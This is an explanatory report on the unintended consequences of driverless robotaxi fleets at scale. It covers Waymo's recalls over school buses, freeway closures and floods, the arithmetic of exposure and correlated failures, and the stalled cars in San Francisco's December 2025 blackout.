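# Unintended consequences of driverless vehicles at scale, and how safety engineers try to anticipate them

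## What counts as an unintended consequence, and why does the size of the fleet matter?

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself within set limits, with no human driver on board ready to take over. SAE International, the engineering body behind the usual scale of automation, calls this Level 4; a Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits. A robotaxi is a driverless vehicle that carries paying passengers. Between 2023 and 2026, companies in the United States and China went from running hundreds of these cars to running thousands, and the larger fleets caused problems that had rarely appeared with the test cars. Robotaxis have driven into closed freeway lanes, stopped in large numbers at the same moment, blocked ambulances, attracted pranksters and added empty cars to city streets. Their makers did not intend these problems, but could have predicted some of them. Safety engineers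 have methods for doing so, though those methods have limits.

### How a robotaxi service works

Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), while Tesla relies on cameras alone (Boshouwers, *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*). Fog or low sun can blind a camera without blinding a radar, so a car with several kinds of sensor can check one against another. The driving software uses the sensor data to identify the objects around the car and predict where they will move, then picks a path and controls the steering and brakes. The hardware and software that do the driving are together called the automated driving system. Waymo's system also uses a detailed map that the company prepares before it starts service in a city.

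A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer designs it to drive. Some of these limits are settings, so a company can shrink the domain quickly. After an unoccupied Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, the company updated its maps to tighten the weather limits, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026).

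Driverless services still need people to support the cars. Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle that asks for help, for instance on whether a lane is really closed. Some companies also let remote operators take control. Tesla's crash statistics include collisions in which an operator had done so, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). A vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, ideally at the kerb. Depot staff charge and clean the cars, and someone has to fetch any that get stranded.

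Because one company maintains the software for all its cars, it can fix or break all of them with one update. In the United States, recalls make such fixes public. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that federal law requires the notice even when the company has already fixed the fault by wireless update. A robotaxi recall therefore doesn't necessarily take any cars off the road.

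### Unintended, unforeseen and unforeseeable

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton published the classic analysis, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, in 1936. He considered only deliberate action and warned against treating "unanticipated" as a synonym for "undesirable". He gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. They may lack the knowledge. They may make an error, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again in changed circumstances. They may want the intended result so badly that they don't consider anything else, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may hold values that require the action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change how people behave, so that the prediction fails.

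Most of this applies to robotaxis. A developer who treats a good record on city streets as evidence about freeways risks Merton's error of habit. Pedestrians who hear that driverless cars always yield may start stepping out in front of them, which would make the forecast of smoother traffic self-defeating.

Later writers mostly say "unintended" where Merton said "unanticipated", but the two words mean different things. *Entanglements and Unintended Consequences of Automated Vehicles* (Verstegen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from design research, "the difference between intended and actual system behavior", where the intention belongs to designers, decision makers or policymakers. This broad definition covers plain software bugs and deliberate misuse by strangers, and it leaves open whether anybody foresaw the effect. Foresight matters a good deal when judging a developer's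 conduct, so it helps to separate three cases.

An effect can be unintended but foreseen. Anyone who has planned a taxi service knows that robotaxis will drive empty miles, with no passenger on board, to reach the next rider or the depot. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. The dispute is over who should bear the burden of an effect the operator knew about, so better prediction would not help.

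An effect can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. After Waymo issued an update meant to prevent collisions, its cars began honking at one another in a reserved parking lot in front of apartment buildings in San Francisco. A further update stopped the honking there but sent the cars to an adjacent cul-de-sac, where they honked again. Verstegen and colleagues collected this case from press reports. Waymo knew when its cars would honk and that it parked them close together, so a review that considered both facts together could have caught the problem.

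Finally, an effect can be unforeseeable with the knowledge of the time. Clear examples are scarce because it is hard to show that nobody could have known, and hindsight makes most things look obvious. A plausible example is that early cars helped to spread puncture vine, a then uncommon plant whose seeds pierced the cars' tyres. Hazard analysis mainly helps with effects that are foreseeable but that nobody has yet foreseen. An operator can deal with unforeseeable effects only by watching the fleet closely and reacting fast.

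### Five kinds of problem

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A robotaxi standing in a traffic lane is a hazard even if the next hour passes without a crash. The hazards and side effects of large fleets fall into five rough categories:

- Rare road situations, which the system handles wrongly. Engineers call a situation that is missing from, or rare in, the training and test data an edge case. Any single edge case may hardly matter, but there are so many kinds that together they carry much of the risk, a pattern known as a heavy tail. In Los Angeles in 2025 a Waymo turned left and drove close to a police standoff while the suspect lay on the road.

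- Correlated failures, in which many vehicles fail at the same time from one shared cause, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. An undated essay on the site Unintended Consequences points out that nobody can trick thousands of individual drivers into crashing together, whereas a hacker who gets into a fleet might manage something close to it.

- Harm done by stopping. A halt is the standard precaution, and in front of a fire station it is the wrong one. NHTSA in 2026 exempted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from rules that require human controls, and it attached a duty to report cars that stop inappropriately on roads as well as crashes, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to launch paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

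- Changed behaviour of other people. In one demonstration on social media, a stop sign on a man's T-shirt brought a Waymo to a full stop in three scenarios out of four.

- Changes in travel and traffic, which need no malfunction at all. If rides get cheaper, people will probably take more of them.

The categories overlap. For example, a blackout that halts a fleet is a correlated failure, and the stopped cars also cause harm when they block a junction.

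### Expected events are rate times miles

Exposure means the miles, hours or encounters over which a failure could occur. With miles as the unit, the expected number of events is simply

expected events = events per mile × miles driven.

Suppose a failure happens on average once in 5 million miles, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. That mileage is an assumption, but it works out to about 137 miles a day, which is plausible for a taxi that works most of the day. A hundred cars would then cover 5 million miles a year, while 4,500 cars, about the size of Waymo's fleet in November 2026, would cover 225 million.

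| Cars | Miles a year | Expected events a year | Average gap between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | 1 | 1 year |
| 4,500 | 225 million | 45 | 8 days |
| 20,000 | 1 billion | 200 | 44 hours |

The software is equally good in all three rows, but the team with 100 cars could easily miss the problem. It would average one event a year, and if events occur independently, the chance of seeing none in a given year is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. The team with 4,500 cars would see one about every week. To keep the average at one a year while growing from 100 cars to 4,500, the developer would have to cut the rate 45-fold, to one event in 225 million miles.

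Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, even though the crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Residents could therefore notice more crashes even as the cars drove more safely.

The formula treats the rate as constant, but fleets usually grow by entering new cities, and the rate can rise with each one because the weather and local habits are different. Miles are also a poor measure of exposure for many edge cases. Exposure to a flooding fault depends on how often cars encounter floods, and a hundred cars may encounter none in a dry year, however far they drive.

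Averages also don't show when failures happen. Suppose each of 4,500 cars stalls once a year. Spread evenly, that makes about twelve stalls a day across all the cities, which recovery crews can probably clear. A single shared fault that stalls all 4,500 cars in the same hour would produce the same yearly total, but crews would have to deal with all the stalls at once.

### Effects that a small fleet cannot have

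Some problems do not occur until the fleet reaches a certain size. In 2025 Riley Walz, a software engineer and self-described prankster, got 50 people to order a Waymo at the same moment to a dead-end street in San Francisco. The empty cars filled the street and waited around ten minutes for riders who never boarded. A company with ten cars in the city could not have had this problem, and testing those cars would not have revealed it, however many miles they drove.

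The honking in the parking lot also depends on the number of cars. A lone car has no neighbour to honk at, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of cars. Since n cars form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, five parked cars form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225. A remote assistance team large enough for the average flow of requests falls behind when hundreds arrive together, and every car in the queue may be stopped in a traffic lane.

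### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo's recalls double as a rough census, since its cars share their software. The two that it filed on 19 November 2026, a date given in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, each cover 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole fleet, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, observes. A recall in May 2026 covered 3,791, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, and one in May 2025 only 1,212. (Those 1,212 cars had received their fix by the end of December 2024, so the number may describe the fleet of that winter.)

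Waymo does not publish how many cars it has in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates for September, which put over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, and smaller numbers elsewhere, across 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo said it provides over half a million trips a week, in a statement reported by KPBS in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*. State figures reported by Hubbard show 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). It had 4,488 cars in late November, so the 2026 target looks doubtful.

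Tesla had 1,841 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles on 27 November, up from 739 on 9 October, according to Tesla Mag's *285 Cybercab en un jour*. Of these, 1,107 were Cybercabs, which have two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. A registered car does not necessarily carry riders, and the number in service may be much lower. Waymo had 1,321 cars on the same register in mid-November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), while Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo's four Texas cities add up to roughly 500. Tesla's mileage is a better guide to its service. Its cars drove 3.1 million miles with no safety employee on board between 22 January and 18 October, in six cities in Texas and Florida, and more than two thirds of those miles were in Austin.

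Zoox carries public passengers in San Francisco and Las Vegas and has passed 1 million riders there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). It began charging fares only in August, in Las Vegas, and its federal exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

China has fleets of similar scale. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities worldwide by October and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to the company's quarterly results (Baidu, 2026). It provided 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, or roughly 250,000 a week, according to an earlier release (Baidu, 2026). Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026)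 reports that its finance chief has reaffirmed a target of 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year.

In the United States, though, the record is mostly Waymo's. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that the company has passed 200 million miles with no human driver. That is over sixty times Tesla's total. Most documented American incidents therefore involve Waymo cars, and the count is little help in judging whether Waymo drives worse than its rivals. Waymo's cars use lidar and detailed maps, so their results, good or bad, do not necessarily apply to a car that has only cameras. A short list of incidents at a smaller operator is also weak evidence of safety. If an event happened once per 5 million miles on average, Tesla's 3.1 million miles would be expected to produce 0.62 events, and the chance of seeing none would be about 54 percent.

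## Which road situations did testing miss, and why did some repairs not hold?

Waymo filed at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026, each over a road situation that its cars had handled wrongly. A recall report describes the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. These reports are the most detailed public record of what Waymo's tests missed, but Waymo writes them, so they give its own view of the causes.

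| Recall | Situation | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup truck on tow at an angle | 444 |
| June 2024 | Poles and similar fixed objects | 672 |
| May 2025 | Gates, chains and other obstacles | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
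| November 2026 | Police officers directing traffic by hand | 4,488 |

The numbers rise mainly because the fleet grew, so they are no guide to how serious each defect was.

### A pickup truck on tow

On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was riding in either car or reported an injury. Waymo said that the pickup was at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane, and that the software wrongly predicted how it would move (Cuthbertson, 2024, *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall*).

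The way a truck points usually shows where it will go next, but a truck on tow goes wherever the tow vehicle pulls it. Waymo's cars share their software, so after the first crash, a second was likely as soon as another car came upon the truck. Two human drivers misjudging the truck's path within minutes of each other would have been an odd coincidence.

The next two recalls involved stationary objects. Zonebourse's *Waymo rappelle 672 véhicules à conduite autonome après une collision en Arizona* reports that after a low-speed collision in an Arizona alley in May 2024, Waymo improved the cars' response to poles and pole-like permanent objects and updated its maps. The recall of May 2025 followed minor crashes with gates and chains. By then NHTSA was investigating 22 incidents, several of which involved objects that "a competent driver would be expected to avoid", as quoted in the Los Angeles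 Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). Some of the gate crashes may have happened before the pole repair, so the order of the recalls doesn't establish that Waymo fixed the response to poles but overlooked chains.

### Stopped school buses

American school buses have a stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. All 50 states require other traffic to stop for it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

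On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation on 17 October, the car stopped, then steered briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove away along its left side. It passed the extended stop sign and passed close to children who were getting off. NHTSA had only this one case, from a media report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

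NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin Independent School District in Texas listed 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Atlanta's schools counted six cases.

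Waymo explained the cause in its December recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses, and these features had not caused the problem before. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

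The fault therefore arose from the courtesy feature and the new predictions together. A test of the feature with the old predictions would have found nothing wrong, and a test of the new predictions without a school bus might also have missed the fault. Field monitoring caught the first known event on 22 September, soon after the wide release. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a repair across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

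There were early reasons to doubt that this explanation was complete. Atlanta's count of six incidents begins in May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If any of them happened before the August release, that release cannot have caused them. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin also told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. These incidents are weaker evidence, because the update did not reach every car until 17 November. A twentieth Austin citation is stronger evidence, because CBS News dates it to after Waymo had called the problem fixed.

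### The remote agent's answer

The best-documented failure after the repair involved human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the failure from video in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, four before the Waymo car and one after it, and there was no crash.

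The car had behaved correctly until it received the wrong answer. The November repair changed how the software ranked courtesy against waiting, so it could not have prevented this event. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, lists what remote assistance needs to work. The software has to recognise that it needs help, and the remote assistant has to understand the scene and have enough time and control to resolve it. Assistants will sometimes be wrong, and Koopman considers it unreasonable to expect the car to notice. He therefore wants companies to train, qualify and monitor the assistants.

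Waymo could also forbid its cars to pass a suspected school bus when only one remote agent has approved it. That would have prevented the January event, but it would leave some cars waiting behind parked buses with their lights off. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote agents nearly six weeks before the event. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked what role they played at stopped school buses and what criteria they used to let a car proceed.

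### Did the school-bus repair work?

In March 2026 WIRED reported that a school district had tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. In November NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the 2025 remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency opened it because most of the known incidents had happened after the remedy was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

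Both statements can be true, but neither shows how well the repair worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. By the time of the query, the repaired software had been on the road for almost a year, or perhaps 36 weeks of school, which is four times as long, with a similar number of cars. If the weekly rate of violations had stayed the same, about four fifths of the incidents would have come after the repair. If only 60 percent did, for example, the rate would have fallen by more than half. The word "most" is therefore consistent with a repair that helped a good deal or one that did nothing.

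Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. The first known event did not lead to one, according to Waymo's own report. The months since March also include the summer holidays. Still, having no citations in several weeks of school in spring and most of an autumn term is a real change from 12 in the seven weeks to mid-November 2025.

NHTSA had asked in its December letter for a better measure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That figure would allow a comparison of violations per encounter before and after the repair, and of both with the rate for human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall. The company claims that its cars now do better than people in this situation, though the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street suggest that the human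 standard is not very high.

### Freeway construction zones

In November 2025 Waymo opened its service to freeways around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. It then made two rounds of repairs to address its vehicles' trouble with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), an amended recall report from July 2026, covers the first half of these events.

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of freeway closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane where work was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other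 freeway hazards, or both.

The April measures did not prevent the May events, probably because the cars entered by a different route. A better list of scheduled closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, but it helps much less when the car is already on the freeway and has to interpret a row of cones.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May and prepared a broader fix. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote agents to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

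The incursions resumed in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) identified two episodes, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were creating a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This opens a gap for crews to clear debris or a crash. Hogan had never heard of the practice before he moved to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the first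 time he met one.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency noted that the latest incidents had followed corrective action for similar ones in May. The Straits Times reports that Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide and, on 19 November, filed the closed-lane recall without a finished remedy. Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

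Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events. There were 13 known entries in the 38 days from 11 April and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October, but these counts are not directly comparable. The two recalls define their incidents differently, and Waymo probably drove more freeway miles in the autumn, having added Miami in May and Austin in September. The June remedy may have lowered the rate per mile, but clearly not by enough, since a single car at speed among road workers could kill someone.

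### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. Waymo defined the defect as the possibility that, on faster roads, its cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

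Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive, to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It did not change how the cars responded to water. A car that came to a flood outside those restrictions, such as one from a burst water main, would presumably still have slowed and driven in. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report once the remedy was ready.

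The restrictions may also have missed some flooded streets. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The recall did not cover slower streets, and some of the flooded ones may have been in that group. If so, the company had defined the problem too narrowly, based on the road where it first appeared.

### Police hand signals

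Futurism's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Flummoxed by Construction Worker's Hand Signals* describes a car that froze when a construction worker waved it on while pointing a stop sign at it. According to the story, Waymo first demonstrated in 2019 that its cars could follow a police officer's signals, and the German inspection company TÜV SÜD later found that Waymo's programme for emergency responders, including the response to hand signals, met industry standards.

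The November 2026 recall concerns a subtler failure. The fullest description is in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a chatty post on an enthusiast site that agrees in outline with the report in The Straits Times. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at an intersection with other officers signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

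A human driver knows that an order to stop still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer. Waymo's software appears to have dropped the order when it could no longer detect the officer. Neither a demonstration nor a test in which the officer stays in view would reveal this. Waymo began sending out a repair in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It is too early to tell whether the repair will hold.

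Comparable evidence for Tesla is scarce. In 2025 NHTSA was investigating Tesla's driving software after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to the Los Angeles Times. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions that the agency later opened an investigation based on 58 incident reports. Both inquiries began before January 2026, when Tesla's count of miles without an employee on board starts, so they provide little evidence of how its driverless cars handle unusual situations.

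### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

Some edge cases come from gaps in the training data. Koopman's team once examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Adding the missing kinds of data can fill such gaps.

He considers another type harder, in which every object is familiar but the combination changes what the car should do. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may be about to cross, so the car should stop, wait and then go. A person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably a construction worker, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A system can recognise the person, the pole and the sign perfectly and still get this wrong. School buses pose a similar problem, because a car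 must obey the stop sign on a bus only when it is extended.

This describes Waymo's cases well. Cones, patrol cars and pickup trucks are all common, and presumably all appear in the company's data. But Koopman holds that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. Every software failure is then an edge case, so the term doesn't help an engineer find the cause of any particular one.

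Waymo's recall reports are more specific, and they point to errors in how the software ranked its goals rather than in perception. In San Antonio, the system had detected the water. In the school-bus cases, the car was already yielding when the goal of getting out of the way took over. On the Bay Area freeway, the software may have put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of the work zone. Each of these goals is sensible in most traffic, and training on thousands more pictures of buses or puddles would not necessarily correct how the software ranks them in a particular context.

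### Repairs that fit the reported case

A second explanation is that Waymo fixed the incidents it had seen but not similar ones. The freeway measures of April 2026 fit this well, since they dealt with closures known in advance and failed a month later at a row of cones. The flood recall may be another example, because it was limited to faster roads. The school-bus repair partly fits, since it removed one reason for driving on, but in January a car drove on for a different reason.

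The June freeway remedy covered recognition, priorities, speed and remote assistance, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Either the remedy was still too narrow in some way that Waymo has not explained, or closures vary so much that even a broad repair leaves many cases open. Koopman argues for the second view. He thinks there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, and that companies cannot catch them all one at a time.

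The school-bus fault first appeared because Waymo had changed its prediction method, a change that seemed unrelated to school buses. Every later update carries some risk of causing another unexpected fault, even if it is meant to fix an earlier one.

### Koopman's conjecture about end-to-end learning

Koopman suggests another reason why retraining may fail, which he calls speculation. Older driving software has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and an engineer can often find the faulty module and change it. In end-to-end learning, a developer trains one large system to go from sensor data to driving decisions. Koopman thinks this makes it easier to get sophisticated behaviour with less engineering at the start. But once the system has learned something bad, engineers have to work out which training data will remove it, which can take a lot of work. He cites the WIRED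 report on the school-bus training as an example of a repair that failed.

Waymo's account of the school-bus fault doesn't fit the conjecture very well. It describes a separate feature for priority vehicles and a separate prediction method, and Waymo's engineers traced the fault within weeks, which suggests that the software has parts people can inspect. But a recall report is not a technical description, and each of those parts could itself be a large learned model. The January event can be explained without a theory of learning, because the car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer.

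Testing the conjecture requires knowing the cause of each violation after November 2025. If remote agents caused most of them, the obvious remedy would be to train and supervise those agents better. If the cars kept committing violations on their own after repeated retraining, Koopman's suspicion would look much stronger. NHTSA's query is meant to identify those causes, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

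## What happens when a whole fleet fails at once?

In the autumn of 2025 almost every Waymo car had the school-bus fault, but the violations happened one at a time because the fault could appear only when a car encountered a stopped school bus. A correlated failure occurs when something triggers a shared weakness everywhere within the same hour.

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. If one is tired or misreads a sign, the next driver is no more likely to make a mistake. Ice or fog can catch out hundreds of drivers on the same morning, but people differ in skill and caution, and they don't need remote help to cross a junction. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as when three Waymo cars entered one closure on US Route 101. They also depend on the same mobile phone networks, depots and remote assistants.

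Suppose 800 robotaxis work in a city and each has a 1 percent chance of stalling on any given evening. If the stalls are independent, the city sees eight on an average evening, and the chance of more than 20 is about one in 10,000. Now suppose the cars never stall individually, but a shared fault stalls all 800 on one evening in a hundred. The long-run average is still eight stalls an evening, and each car is as reliable as before, but this second fleet could go months without a stall and look better than the first.

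### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation run by the local utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected about 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Smart Cities Dive, and traffic lights went dark across the area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. Waymo said in a blog post the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage had caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions until an assistant answered. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution in its early days, when only a few cars shared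 the assistants.

Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services, let us reconstruct the day. Waymo submitted one (Waymo, 2026). The city's transport agency wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's outage begins |
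| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start ringing its hotline for first responders |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
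| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stuck robotaxis |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff first called Waymo about it at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company himself.

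The hotline and remote assistance are separate services, but they failed together. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told the city's supervisors in March that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to first responders. In a smaller incident earlier, on 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

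Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals until about 5 p.m. City records suggest problems began sooner, though one blocked fire engine and an unknown number of early calls don't amount to a fleet failure. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo explained, according to The Voice of San Francisco, that its protocol was to get riders to their destinations first and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic.

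An earlier suspension would probably have helped, but it would not have cleared the streets by itself. Although Waymo could stop taking bookings immediately, its cars still had to park or drive back through the same dark junctions. This is probably why the city's reports peaked after the suspension.

The city identified 42 incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stuck Waymo car blocked a vehicle from Muni, the city's public transport system, and one Muni vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA believes the true numbers were much higher, because its staff were too busy to write reports.

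### How many cars stalled?

Accounts of the blackout often give a figure of 1,500 to 1,600, but they differ on whether it refers to robotaxis or stoppages. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

Wang is right. Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 p.m. in its filing, and 829 of its cars drove in the affected area during those hours. At most 829 cars can have stalled, and the stoppages average almost two per car in the area. Waymo has not said how many different cars stalled. At a hearing on 9 January it declined to release the stoppage data, claiming confidentiality. Its representative said only that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays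 mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the totals three weeks later.

California defines a stoppage as a halt of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that its total includes halts in ordinary congestion and halts where the help may not have been necessary. The total therefore overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings could have involved one. But a two-minute stoppage and an hour-long one count the same in the total, and Waymo has not released the durations.

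In more than 96 percent of the stoppages, the car resumed driving on its own. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, although some had already parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four.

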